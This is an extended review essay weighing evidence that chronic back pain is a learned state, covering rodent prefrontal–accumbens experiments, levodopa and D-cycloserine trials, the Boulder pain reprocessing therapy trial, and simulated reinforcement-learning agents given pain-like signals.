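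Pulling a paw away is a reflex, and a rat may do it without suffering, so the researchers also tested whether the rats would seek out the stimulation. Over four days, each rat spent time in one chamber with the light on and in another with it off. Injured rats later preferred the chamber where they had received the light, but uninjured rats did not, so the stimulation was probably not just pleasant in itself. The stimulation also restored the injured rats' preference for sugar water.

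In *Inhibition of the Prefrontal Projection to the Nucleus Accumbens Enhances Pain Sensitivity*, Zhou, Martinez and colleagues (2018) used light to silence the pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens. This made the animals more sensitive to pain and made pain more aversive. The pathway therefore seems to restrain pain normally, not only when it is artificially stimulated.

These effects are not specific to chronic pain. In Lee's experiment, stimulation also made rats slower to withdraw an uninjured paw from heat, and *Corticostriatal Regulation of Acute Pain* found that driving the pathway reduces acute pain. Lee and colleagues measured sensitivity while the light switched on and off every 30 seconds, and did not establish whether any relief outlasted the stimulation. The cut nerve also kept producing abnormal signals. These experiments are strong evidence that the pathway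 modulates pain, but they do not show that the pain was learned.

Other ways of raising activity in the circuit have similar effects. In rats, drugs that strengthen excitatory signals in the accumbens partly reproduced the relief (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *AMPAkines potentiate the corticostriatal pathway to reduce acute and chronic pain*). In *A mesocortical glutamatergic pathway modulates neuropathic pain independent of dopamine co-release*, mice with the same nerve injury as Lee's rats preferred a chamber where light stimulated excitatory inputs to the prelimbic cortex from the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region where many dopamine neurons lie. As the title indicates, this relief did not depend on dopamine, so changing activity in this circuit can affect pain without a dopamine teaching signal.

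### Relief as negative reinforcement

Learning theories assume that relief from pain teaches an animal what to do. Navratilova, Xie and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Pain relief produces negative reinforcement through activation of mesolimbic reward-valuation circuitry*. They made a one-centimetre cut in a hind paw of male rats. The next day, they injected salt water into each rat's leg and put the rat in one chamber. Four hours later, they numbed the leg with lidocaine and put the rat in another chamber.

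After one pairing, the injured rats preferred the chamber where their leg had gone numb. Rats without a cut developed no preference, and neither did injured rats when the researchers numbed the other leg. Four days after the cut, the paw was still oversensitive to heat, but numbing the leg no longer produced a preference, probably because the constant ache had gone. Animal studies that measure only how quickly a paw withdraws may therefore fail to show whether the animal is in constant pain.

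Dopamine in the accumbens rose by up to 63% after the nerve block, compared with about 500% after cocaine. When the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens before numbing the leg, the rats developed no preference for the place where the leg was numbed. Lidocaine doesn't need dopamine in the brain to numb a leg, so the dopamine blocker probably left the numbness intact and either made relief less rewarding or stopped the rats from learning where it had happened.

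This is good evidence that relief acts as negative reinforcement through the reward circuit. But the experiment measured where the rats chose to go rather than how long their pain lasted. Their ongoing pain seems to have faded within days, even though they could learn from relief. The experiment supports an assumption of the learning theories but doesn't show that this kind of learning prolongs pain.

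### Low dopamine and lost motivation

Nerve injury also affects how hard animals will work for rewards. *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* (Cerqueira-Nunes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research in rodents. In one study, mice with a partly tied sciatic nerve had less dopamine in the accumbens within three days. They showed less preference for sugar water and worked less for food, although they could move normally. A drug that blocks the sigma-1 receptor restored their dopamine and motivation.

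The review reports that rats also worked harder for sugar when researchers directly activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuitry Identified That May Be Responsible for Negative Emotional Aspects* reports that changing activity in a circuit behind the loss of motivation restored it in rodents in pain. Low dopamine therefore seems to cause some of the loss. These animals were injured before they lost motivation, which makes it more likely that the low effort Alldritt and colleagues found in people with chronic back pain is a result of their pain.

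Low dopamine fits poorly with the idea that people stay in pain because they learn too well from relief. If learning from relief requires dopamine and nerve injury reduces dopamine, injured animals should learn less from relief and form weaker habits based on it. A failure to learn that movement has become safe would fit better. But dopamine may not fall after every injury, since Navratilova and colleagues found normal resting levels in the accumbens a day after a paw incision.

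### The conflict between rats and patients

In the 2012 study, patients with stronger connectivity between the medial prefrontal cortex and accumbens were more likely to stay in pain, but stimulating the same pathway in rats relieves pain. The human finding is uncertain because the Yale study did not clearly replicate it. If the finding is right, researchers still need to reconcile it with the animal experiments.

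The simplest explanation is that functional connectivity, being only a correlation, can rise even when one region drives the other less. Suppose activity in the accumbens is the sum of two independent parts:

accumbens = w × prefrontal activity + other input

Here w is the strength of the prefrontal drive. If prefrontal activity has a standard deviation of 1 and the other input has a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the two regions is

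r = w / √(w² + s²)

| Prefrontal drive (w) | Variation in other input (s) | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The drive has halved, but the correlation has risen because the other input now varies much less. Patients with high connectivity could therefore have a weak pathway. Researchers could test this by driving the pathway in a rat at different strengths while measuring functional connectivity in a scanner. None of the experiments described here did this.

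A second possibility is that the scans measure different cells from the ones the lasers control. *Bidirectional optogenetic modulation of prefrontal-hippocampal connectivity in pain-related working memory deficits* contrasts two findings in rats, that exciting prefrontal inputs to the core of the accumbens relieves pain and that shutting down the shell, the outer part of the accumbens, does too. The accumbens also has two main types of output neuron, which carry different dopamine receptors (D1 and D2), and *Relief of neuropathic pain by cell-specific manipulation of nucleus accumbens dopamine* (2022) reports relief from manipulating each type separately. Lee and colleagues point out that the anterior cingulate, a cortical area next to the prelimbic area, makes pain more unpleasant even though it also connects to the core.

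Rodent experiments have shown that the exact target matters, but human scans are far too coarse to separate the cells targeted in those experiments. A later trial by Apkarian's group, for example, measured connectivity between blocks of tissue 10 mm on each side. The rodent findings do not explain the human result, because nobody has shown which cells produce the stronger connectivity in patients.

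High connectivity could also be compensation. If the pathway restrains pain, people with worse pain may be using it more, much as people with worse headaches take more painkillers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which silencing the pathway made pain worse. But compensation would require more prefrontal output in lasting pain, and the animal evidence on that is mixed. Ong and colleagues cite studies in which nerve injury made prelimbic output neurons fire less, and one in which it made medial prefrontal neurons more excitable.

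Timing might matter too. The 2012 patients had been in pain for about 13 weeks at their first scan, whereas Lee's rats had been injured two to four weeks earlier. The pathway might encourage harmful learning at one stage and relieve pain at another. Immediate relief doesn't seem to depend on the stage, because driving the pathway reduced acute pain as well as pain two and four weeks after an injury. The effect on learning is untested. To test it, researchers would need to drive or silence the pathway for the first few days after an injury, stop, and measure pain weeks later.

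Of these explanations, the difference between two regions being active together and one driving the other seems the most likely to matter, because it applies whether or not the other explanations are correct. It also means that the rat experiments do not refute the 2012 finding. They also do not support the claim that strong connectivity causes lasting pain, since driving the only pathway researchers have tested this way has the opposite effect.

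### From modulating pain to maintaining it

*Sex-Specific Pharmacotherapy for Back Pain* (Reckziegel, Tétreault and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the best animal evidence for a stronger claim, which comes from Apkarian's group. After a nerve injury in rodents, dopamine in the accumbens falls, and neurons there with D2 receptors become abnormally excitable, lose some of their branches and receive fewer synaptic inputs. Several days of treatment with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen reversed many of these changes and reduced pain behaviour. The combination worked well when given within days of the injury but less well later.

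This result is close to what the theory predicts, since an early treatment reversed changes in the accumbens and the pain eased. But both drugs act throughout the body, and neither worked on its own. The accumbens may have recovered because the animals hurt less. The better response to early treatment could also be due to inflammation in the injured nerve.

Cerqueira-Nunes and colleagues made a more targeted change by manipulating MEF2C, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, in the accumbens. They report that this restored dopamine signalling and that persistent nerve pain depends partly on disrupted MEF2C signalling there. However, the benefits they list are reductions in negative emotion and anxiety-like behaviour, which could occur while the pain itself continued.

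Some evidence from humans also suggests that dopamine and the midbrain affect pain. In one study described in *Association between Chronic Pain and Alterations in the Mesolimbic Dopaminergic System* (Yang, Boudier-Revéret and colleagues, 2020), 18 people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, had low pain thresholds that returned to normal on dopaminergic drugs. In another, 21 people with severe cluster headache received electrical stimulation of the ventral tegmental area. After about 18 months, their headaches were 60% less frequent and 30% less severe. These results again concern the modulation of pain, in conditions quite unlike back pain.

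### Levodopa for recent back pain

Reckziegel and colleagues then tested levodopa and naproxen in people. Their trial is the most direct test so far of whether a drug acting on this circuit can stop back pain from becoming chronic. They enrolled 72 people who had had back pain for 4 to 20 weeks. Eleven were judged from brain scans to have a low risk of lasting pain and received no treatment. The other 61 took naproxen with either levodopa or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the researchers followed them for another 12 weeks. The main outcome was the share of people whose pain had fallen by at least 20% after six months.

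| | Levodopa and naproxen | Placebo and naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 31 | 30 |
| Completed six months | 21 | 28 |
| Pain down by at least 20% | 15 of 20 with data (75%) | 21 of 27 with data (78%) |
| Average fall in pain | 53% | 58% |

The trial found no significant benefit from levodopa on its main outcome, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response runs from 27 percentage points worse with levodopa to 22 points better. The researchers had planned to recruit 186 people but ran short of money.

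They had also expected 90% of the placebo group to have persisting pain, but only 22% did. Naproxen may have worked unusually well, or most of these people may have been going to recover anyway, which would mean the brain scans were poor at identifying people at high risk. The trial had no untreated high-risk group, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare men and women, partly because women release less dopamine in the accumbens. They found a strong interaction between sex and treatment (p = 0.007 for daily pain ratings), which remained in two more conservative analyses. Women reported less pain with levodopa than with placebo. Levodopa did not improve the average results, so any benefit to women must have been offset by worse results in men.

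All six women with outcome data in the levodopa group responded, compared with 9 of 14 men. However, 11 women had started in this group, and if the five without data all failed to respond, the women's response rate would be 55%. Even six out of six is compatible with a true response rate as low as 54%. The result is worth testing in a larger trial, as the researchers propose, but the subgroup is too small to support their conclusion that this is the first evidence of preventing chronic back pain with sex-specific drug treatment.

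Three months after participants stopped taking the drugs, the effect of treatment on accumbens–prefrontal connectivity also differed between men and women (p = 0.031). This suggests that levodopa had a lasting effect on the circuit, but the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the three connections tested. When the researchers contacted 40 participants 3.3 years after the trial began, pain was about the same as at the end of treatment. A successful preventive drug would produce lasting relief, but ordinary recovery could explain it too.

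### D-cycloserine for established back pain

D-cycloserine is an antibiotic that partly activates the NMDA receptor, a protein at synapses that many forms of learning depend on. Ong and colleagues report that infusing the drug into the medial prefrontal cortex relieved pain in rats with a nerve injury. According to MedPath's *D-cycloserine in the Management of Chronic Low Back Pain*, the researchers behind the first human trial expected the drug to help extinguish the emotional memory of back pain, which might reduce suffering even if the intensity of the pain stayed the same.

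That pilot trial, Schnitzer, Torbey and colleagues' *A randomized placebo-controlled pilot study of the efficacy and safety of D-cycloserine*, found a moderate difference in pain in favour of the drug (an effect size of 0.4), but it was not significant (p = 0.14). A larger trial, *D-Cycloserine for Treatment of Chronic Low Back Pain*, randomized 203 people to D-cycloserine or placebo for 12 weeks. It also found no significant difference in its main outcome, pain, which was 0.07 points lower on a 10-point scale with the drug (95% confidence interval from 0.67 points lower to 0.53 higher). The difference was still negligible 12 weeks after treatment ended, and the exploratory outcomes showed no significant effect either.

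The trial ended early for lack of funding, according to its registry entry, *D-cycloserine for the Treatment of Chronic, Refractory Low Back Pain* (2018). Stopping early matters less here than in the levodopa trial, because the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of one point or more.

D-cycloserine taken on its own therefore does not usefully relieve chronic back pain. The implications for the learning theories are less clear, because extinction requires new experience as well as a brain that is ready to learn from it. In the prediction-error rule, a drug that improves learning would raise the learning rate. But if a patient expects bending to have a value of −6 and it still hurts that much, the error is zero, and the expectation stays at −6 however high the rate. Such a drug could help only if patients also had experiences that were less painful than they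 expected. A fairer test of the theories would combine the drug with a programme of movements chosen to provide those experiences.

The most recent trial paired D-cycloserine with magnetic brain stimulation instead. ReachMD's *Adjunctive D-Cycloserine in Fibromyalgia iTBS Trial* (2026) reports that everyone received the stimulation with either the drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial at 47 participants because a planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how much fibromyalgia affected their lives. Both groups improved markedly, but without a sham-stimulation group the trial cannot show whether the stimulation was responsible. Depressive symptoms improved more with D-cycloserine, so the drug may have affected mood without providing the broader benefit the researchers sought.

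## Can chronic pain be unlearned?

Patients in the D-cycloserine trials took a drug intended to help them unlearn their pain, but the trials didn't include experiences that would contradict what they had learned. Some psychological treatments provide such experiences. If chronic pain is a learned state, these treatments should reduce the pain itself as well as help people live with it.

### What the treatments try to change

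The usual comparison is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to question catastrophic thoughts about pain and to cope better with pain. Its main aim is to improve daily functioning, and pain relief is a secondary aim.

Exposure therapy began as a treatment for anxiety disorders, and its use for chronic pain draws on the fear-avoidance model. For example, a patient who believes that lifting a heavy box will damage their back states this prediction, lifts the box, and compares it with what happened. In graded exposure, patients start with movements they fear less and work up to those they fear more. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* (Schemer, Glogan and colleagues, 2026), a report from a meeting of specialists, traces the use of exposure therapy for chronic pain to a 2001 study of four people with back pain. Each had exposure therapy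 either before or after a programme of gradually increasing activity. Their fear and catastrophizing decreased only during exposure.

Pain reprocessing therapy (PRT) includes exposure but aims to end the pain. Therapists explain that the pain is a false alarm from the brain, and support this with evidence from the patient's history. Patients then pay attention to the pain while sitting or making a feared movement, and practise seeing it as harmless. They also work on stress and difficult emotions.

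The prediction-error rule shows why exposure alone might not relieve pain. Suppose a patient with back pain expects bending to cause pain of 6 out of 10 and thinks it has an 80% chance of doing damage. The patient bends, which does no damage but hurts as much as expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expected chance of damage falls to 40%, but the expected pain stays at 6. Correcting the belief about damage would reduce the pain only if that belief contributes to it, which is a premise of PRT.

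### The Boulder trial

*Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care* (Ashar, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) tested PRT in 151 people from Boulder, Colorado, who had had back pain for an average of ten years. All rated their pain at least 4 out of 10 at screening. The researchers excluded anyone whose leg pain was worse than their back pain, which can indicate an irritated nerve.

The PRT group had a one-hour video consultation with a physician and eight one-hour therapy sessions over four weeks. The placebo group watched two videos about the power of placebos and then had one injection that they knew was only salt water. The third group continued their usual care. The five-year figures in the table come from Meenu Vaid MD's *Boulder Back Pain Study*, a summary by a physician who offers PRT.

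| | PRT | Placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomized | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Average pain before treatment (0–10) | 4.22 | 4.16 | 3.91 |
| After treatment | 1.18 | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| One year later | 1.51 | 2.79 | 3.00 |
| Five years later | 1.93 | 3.19 | 2.60 |
| Pain of 0 or 1 after treatment | 33 of 50 (66%) | 10 of 51 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Pain-free or nearly so after five years | 21 of 38 (55%) | 10 of 39 (26%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |

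Ashar and colleagues measure the differences between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. After treatment, g was 1.14 against placebo and 1.74 against usual care. A year later, it was 0.70 and 1.05. Psychological treatments for chronic back pain rarely reduce pain this much.

The five-year result is encouraging but less precise, because a quarter of the participants did not respond. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pain-free rates between PRT and usual care runs from 3 percentage points worse to 41 points better with PRT. If everyone who did not respond was still in pain, the pain-free rates were 42% with PRT, 20% with placebo and 26% with usual care. Similar ideas may also have helped the usual-care group somewhat, since the researchers gave them a pain workbook and access to a self-help website,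 Unlearn Your Pain, after the first four weeks. *Brain Retraining Yields Lasting Relief of Chronic Back Pain* (2025) quotes the researchers as concluding that PRT can bring lasting recovery "for some patients".

### What changed in the brain

The researchers scanned patients before and after treatment while a device distended their backs by one of four amounts. On a 100-point scale, pain from this pressure fell 13 points more with PRT than with placebo. This is useful evidence because the researchers controlled the input, which nobody can do with ordinary back pain.

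The brain results are weaker. The researchers found 16 regions that were more active when the pressure hurt more. PRT reduced activity in two of them compared with placebo (the anterior midcingulate cortex and the anterior prefrontal cortex) and in one compared with usual care (the left anterior insula). If they tested all 16 regions against both control groups at their threshold of 0.05, chance would produce 1.6 such results on average. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were modest and that some were not significant after correction for testing the whole brain.

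The researchers looked for an effect of treatment in the nucleus accumbens but reported none there, and they did not test its connectivity with the medial prefrontal cortex. The trial therefore provides no evidence that PRT works by reversing a change in the corticostriatal circuit.

### Who took part

The participants were relatively well educated and active, with mild to moderate pain, so the results may not apply to people with severe pain or less education. They also had primary chronic back pain, which has no clear bodily cause. This is the right group for testing a learning theory, but selecting it depends on a doctor's judgement. In the PRT group, 20 patients already had spinal scans, and every scan showed at least one abnormality, with a median of four. The trial's physician judged that none of them was causing the pain.

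The judgement is reasonable, since many people without pain have similar scans. The recoveries suggest that it was often right, because a worn disc is unlikely to heal during four weeks of psychological treatment. But if PRT fails, a clinician can say that the patient's pain had a bodily cause after all. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify patients before treatment and report how well the classification predicted who recovered.

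### Expectation and attention

Patients and therapists knew who was getting PRT, and hope or a wish to please a therapist can lower pain ratings. The placebo group was meant to control for this, and Ashar and colleagues cite evidence that open placebos work about as well as deceptive ones. But the placebo group's pain fell only about half a point more than the usual-care group's. One injection is also a poor match for nine hours with experts in the therapy who also co-wrote the study. Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* lists several of the researchers' financial interests, including books, a pain clinic and fees for training clinicians in PRT.

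A stronger placebo might have narrowed the gap. Feldy's *Open label placebo for chronic low back pain* describes a 2026 trial in which 130 people with chronic back pain took either a painkiller or pills they knew were inactive. Those who took the inactive pills and also watched an encouraging video improved about as much as those on the painkiller.

Personal attention probably explains less of the effect. In *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025), 2,331 people received CBT from a health coach, did a CBT programme alone online, or continued their usual care. Epocrates' *Telehealth and online CBT improved outcomes in chronic pain* reports that after three months, pain had fallen by at least 30% in 32% of the coached group, 27% of the online group and 21% of the usual-care group. The coach added about five percentage points,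 but ConsultantLive's *Remote CBT for chronic pain shows modest but lasting benefits* reports that this advantage had disappeared by six months. In the Boulder trial, the gap between PRT and placebo was 46 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the patients and outcomes differed, and an expert who confidently promises recovery may have more influence than a health coach.

Expectation is harder to control for because, according to the prediction theory, changing it should relieve the pain. A control treatment that changed patients' expectations of pain as much as PRT does should therefore work equally well, leaving no difference between the groups. Researchers can still test whether the reason for the new expectation matters by giving another group an equally convincing treatment that promises to fix a problem in the back. If both groups recovered equally, PRT's explanation about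 the brain would be unnecessary, though expectation might still be the cause.

Panzel found that PRT, which targeted back pain, also made quiet sounds less unpleasant than placebo did. Unlearning a link between bending and danger would not obviously have this effect, so it is less likely to be the whole explanation. Sensations in general may have come to feel less threatening, or patients may tend to give milder ratings after therapy.

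### Exposure improves activity more clearly than pain

If false beliefs about damage sustain chronic pain, exposure therapy should relieve it better than CBT. In a trial that Schemer and colleagues describe, exposure improved functioning more than CBT did, but the two did not differ in their effect on pain intensity. Five sessions of exposure worked about as well as ten.

This appears to conflict with the model in *Homeostasis after injury*, in which constant pain is proportional to the belief in an injury. Under that model, exposure should have reduced pain more than CBT if it weakened the belief more, but CBT may have weakened it just as much. In a trial described in Feldy's *Chronic low back pain*, 521 people received cognitive therapy, mindfulness training, behaviour therapy or usual care. Fear of movement and confidence in moving predicted each other from week to week, whichever therapy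 people received.

Cognitive functional therapy has had better results for pain. Physiotherapists combine exposure with helping people change how they understand their pain and habits such as how they sleep. Schemer and colleagues report that in a large recent trial it reduced pain and disability compared with usual care, and the benefits lasted three years. This is the best support for retraining from outside the PRT group, but the treatment has so many parts that we cannot tell from the trial which one relieved the pain.

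### From treatment to cause

Even if PRT relieves pain by teaching people something, learning need not have caused the pain. People can relearn to walk after a stroke, even though brain damage caused their paralysis. PRT might likewise teach people to reduce pain that has some other cause, such as an over-responsive spinal cord.

Treatments based on different ideas also help. According to Consultant360, mindfulness and CBT brought comparable improvements in a 2025 trial of people taking opioids for chronic back pain. *Comparison of percutaneous 60-day peripheral nerve stimulation of the lumbar medial branches* reports that more people had at least 50% pain relief three months after electrical stimulation of nerves in the back than with usual care. The stimulation involved no attempt to change their beliefs.

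Ashar and colleagues report that pain fell along with the beliefs their treatment targeted. In the PRT group, people with larger drops in fear of movement and belief in injury also had more pain relief (a correlation of 0.44). Changes in these beliefs during treatment statistically explained part of PRT's effect on later pain, whereas changes in catastrophizing did not. In a further analysis, *Reattribution to Mind-Brain Processes and Recovery From Chronic Back Pain* (Ashar, Lumley and colleagues, 2023) examined what patients said, in their own words, caused their pain. Schemer and colleagues report that a shift from bodily causes to the mind or brain also helped explain the relief.

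But pain relief during treatment also accounted for part of the later change in beliefs. People whose backs stop hurting have good reason to conclude that they aren't injured. The researchers measured both changes over the same four weeks, so they cannot tell which came first. Weekly measurements would help, as would a trial that changed some patients' beliefs about injury before giving them any other part of the treatment.

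### Relapse

A fear can return after exposure therapy because extinction usually leaves the old memory in place. Schemer and colleagues distinguish spontaneous recovery, in which the fear returns with time, from renewal, in which it returns in a new setting. Someone who has learned in a clinic that lifting is safe may become afraid again when moving house. Therapists try to prevent this by having patients practise different movements in several places.

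Ashar told Behounek (2026), in *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds*, that "your brain can unlearn the pain". "Unlearn" is too strong if the old memory survives. Average pain in the PRT group rose from 1.18 to 1.93 over the five years, which could be because old associations sometimes returned. But the benefit of almost any treatment can fade, and people can hurt their backs again.

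Relapse is poor evidence that chronic pain is learned unless the theory predicts when relapse will happen. If extinction explains the relief, pain should return more often in settings unlike those where patients practised, and less often in people who practised in many settings. The Boulder trial did not test this. Many of its patients stayed well for years, perhaps because the belief that pain is a false alarm applies to any movement, whereas lifting a weight safely in a clinic gives them little reason to expect that lifting a sofa will be safe.

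### Results that would count against learning

The strongest evidence against the idea that chronic pain can be unlearned would be patients who stop expecting movement to hurt or harm them, repeatedly move without harm, and still have as much pain as similar patients who did neither. The exposure trial comes closest to this result, but it compared exposure with another active treatment, so it does not show that corrected beliefs have no effect on pain.

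Learning theories would also be weakened if retraining worked equally well whether or not the body was still producing pain signals, because PRT would then look like a general way to reduce pain. In a small study by Schemer and colleagues of exposure in people with nerve pain from diabetes, activity and disability improved only slightly, and the changes were not significant. This fits the learned-state view, but many participants dropped out. Some of the participants' caution was also sensible, since diabetic nerve damage can leave people unable to feel an injury.

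If learning turns acute pain chronic, correcting that learning early should prevent some chronic pain. Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *A Four-Arm Trial Tested the Common First Steps for New Back Pain* (2026) reports on 1,000 people whose recent back pain seemed likely to last. Of those given coached self-management, 67% halved their disability, compared with 54% of those given standard medical care. The benefit is worthwhile, but less disability does not necessarily mean less pain.

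Finally, PRT might do no better than an equally intensive treatment with a different rationale. The closest existing test is a fibromyalgia trial of emotional awareness and expression therapy, which also attributes pain to the brain but focuses on avoided emotions. *The Role of Behavioral and Psychological Interventions in Chronic Ocular Pain* reports that 22.5% of people who received this therapy had at least 50% less pain, compared with 8.3% after CBT. Two of the Boulder researchers also worked on the trial, so it is not independent support.

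Evidence on PRT from other teams is still preliminary. Selkirk, Deutsch and colleagues report in *Treating Nociplastic Pain is Possible* that 17 of 19 patients completed a PRT programme at a Canadian pain clinic, but there was no control group. Ashar told Behounek that a second trial, with a better control group, had gone well, though its results were still unpublished in March 2026. That month the University of Colorado also began comparing PRT with CBT and usual care in 360 veterans, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Psychological Options for Wellness and Recovery (POWeR) Trial for Veterans*. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in January 2028, according to BiotechHunter's listing of the same title.

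## Could a reinforcement learner acquire a state like chronic pain?

Learning theories of chronic pain take much of their mathematics from reinforcement learning, so researchers could test them on an artificial learner by injuring it, letting it heal, and seeing what remains. Unlike researchers who study patients, they would control the signals from the body and so would know whether an injury was still producing them.

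The answer depends on which features of chronic pain must persist in the learner. Someone with chronic back pain may avoid bending, expect bending to hurt, and hurt while lying still. The counterparts in an artificial learner are lasting avoidance, a lasting expectation of bad outcomes, and a lasting negative signal. A very simple agent shows that a learner can have the avoidance and the expectation without the signal.

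### Avoidance without punishment

Suppose an agent can either use a limb or rest it. While the limb was injured, using it paid −1, and the agent learned to expect that. The limb has now healed and using it pays +1. Resting always pays 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected value of using the limb after n more tries is

V = 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

This is −0.06 after six tries and +0.04 after seven, so seven tries would be enough for the agent to prefer using the limb.

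But the agent has no reason to make them, because it expects −1 from using the limb and 0 from resting, so it never recovers unless some of its choices are random. Designers often make such agents choose at random a small share of the time. If 1% of choices are random, half of those are still rest, so the agent uses the limb about once in 200 steps and needs about 1,400 steps to recover.

Throughout, the agent receives and expects a reward of 0. It misses out on a reward of 1 at every step but receives no punishment. It is more like someone who gave up skiing after a bad fall than someone in pain. A learner can easily acquire lasting avoidance and a lasting bad expectation, because it only has to stop exploring too soon.

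### A gridworld agent with constant "pain"

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, came closer to a lasting negative signal. Their agents infer whether they are in pain and subtract the result from their reward. Each agent occupies a 7 × 7 grid with food on one square, and it receives +1 for every step it spends on the food and 0 for every other step. In the harder version of the task, an agent runs for 5,000 steps and the food moves to another corner every 1,250.

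The agents learn from a subjective reward, which Petrowski and Gašić call well-being:

well-being = happiness − weight × pain

Happiness can include the food reward, the reward minus what the agent expected, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. Pain is the probability the agent assigns to being in a hidden "pain" state. A step with negative happiness counts as a noxious signal, and any other step counts as a harmless one. The agent updates its belief with either "normal" or "chronic" settings, which Petrowski and Gašić adapted from Eckert and colleagues' model.

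They tried more than 312,000 reward functions in each environment. The table shows how many steps the best agents spent on the food when it moved, averaged over 300 runs.

| What happiness included | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food reward and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Comparison with the aspiration level | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
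| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The chronic agents did best in every row. In the second row, however, the chronic agent's total well-being over its life was negative, while the normal agent's was positive. The chronic agent's well-being rose to about zero when it was on the food and dropped again when the food moved. Petrowski and Gašić compare this to addiction, in which a drug brings brief relief from an otherwise unpleasant state.

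### What the chronic settings do

As in Eckert and colleagues' simulated patient, the chronic settings make the signals uninformative, so the agent's belief depends only on the transition probabilities. Pain begins with probability 0.7 and ends with probability 0.2, so the belief settles at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. The agent starts at 0.777, so its belief hardly changes. The "chronic pain" is therefore a constant deduction from every reward. Petrowski and Gašić come close to saying this when they compare it to a fixed aspiration level.

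The third row of the table supports this reading. The agents in that row already subtract a constant, their aspiration level, and with chronic pain added they spent only seven more of their 5,000 steps on the food.

In the first row, even the normal pain is constant. The food reward is never negative, so every signal is harmless and the agent's belief settles at about 0.05. The chronic agent did better than the normal one because its constant deduction and learning rate were different, not because it perceived its own state differently.

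The deduction also explains why well-being rises only to zero. For the best chronic agent in the first row, a step on the food is worth 0.7 and pain has a weight of 0.9. The deduction is therefore 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.70. This leaves 0 for a step on the food and −0.70 for any other step.

### Why a constant penalty can help

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. If the constant is c, the value of every action changes by the same amount:

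c / (1 − γ)

The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. Petrowski and Gašić used 0.99, so a penalty of 0.70 per step lowers every value by 70.

This is true of a task that continues indefinitely, like the one on the grid, but it may not be true if the agent can end the task. Suppose food worth 1 is ten steps away and each step carries a penalty of 0.4. The agent loses 3 overall by fetching the food and nothing by quitting, so the penalty changes the best choice from fetching to quitting.

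Even in a continuing task, a constant penalty can change how an agent learns, because the agent's initial values don't shift along with the rewards. Petrowski and Gašić do not report their initial values, but they modelled their experiments on *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022), which set all initial values to zero.

Dubey and colleagues show the effect in a row of four squares with food in the last one. Their agent subtracts an aspiration level of 0.95 from every reward. The first square therefore gets a negative value, and the agent moves to the second, which still has a value of zero. The second and third squares then lose value in the same way, so the agent soon reaches the food. An agent that subtracts nothing values every empty square at zero and wanders among them at random.

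For this kind of learner, a penalty works like optimistic initial values. If its initial values were zero, the best chronic agent in the first row learned the same way as a pain-free agent would with all initial values set to 70. Food worth 0.7 per step could yield at most 70 (0.7/0.01), so the agent behaves as if it expected to find food everywhere.

A constant penalty could even lead the agent that keeps resting its healed limb to use it again. Suppose a penalty of 2 per step begins after the limb has healed. Resting now gives a reward of −2, and after seven steps its expected value has fallen from 0 to −1.04. This is lower than the −1 the agent expects from using the limb, so it tries using the limb. It receives 1 − 2 = −1, as it expected, and so it keeps using the limb.

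This is nearly the opposite of the tonic pain that Seymour and colleagues describe, which keeps an injured animal still. A penalty that grew with activity would keep an agent still too, but Petrowski and Gašić's penalty is the same whatever the agent does.

The benefit also depends on the size of the penalty. When happiness included the food reward and expectation, the chronic settings produced both the best and the worst agents. Dubey and colleagues similarly found that agents did badly when their aspiration level was too high.

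Petrowski and Gašić gave their agents chronic pain by fixing the settings in advance. The belief of 0.78 did not result from an injury, and painless experience could not lower it. The experiment therefore shows how a permanent negative signal affects a learner, but not how a learner could acquire one.

### A simulated knee that remembers

Experience does have a lasting effect on the agents in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026). Some are floor layers whose knees wear out at different rates that the agents don't know. They can work from age 16 to 65. Each year the agent divides its time among eight kinds of working day, aiming for the highest output while keeping the expected "felt cost" below a ceiling. It learns the felt cost of a kind of work only by doing it, and the felt-cost signal stops when the work stops.

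An agent that remembers only its latest year treats all other work as painless, so it goes back to heavy work 6.6 times in one working life. If it remembers what each kind of work felt like, it never goes back.

Maass also simulated care robots that lift patients until their safety certification lapses.

| | No signal | Signal, short memory | Signal, lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor layer: age when work ends | 55.2 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
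| Floor layer: career output | 33.7 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| Care robot: months in service | 51.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Care robot: output | 36.9 | 150.8 | 136.1 |

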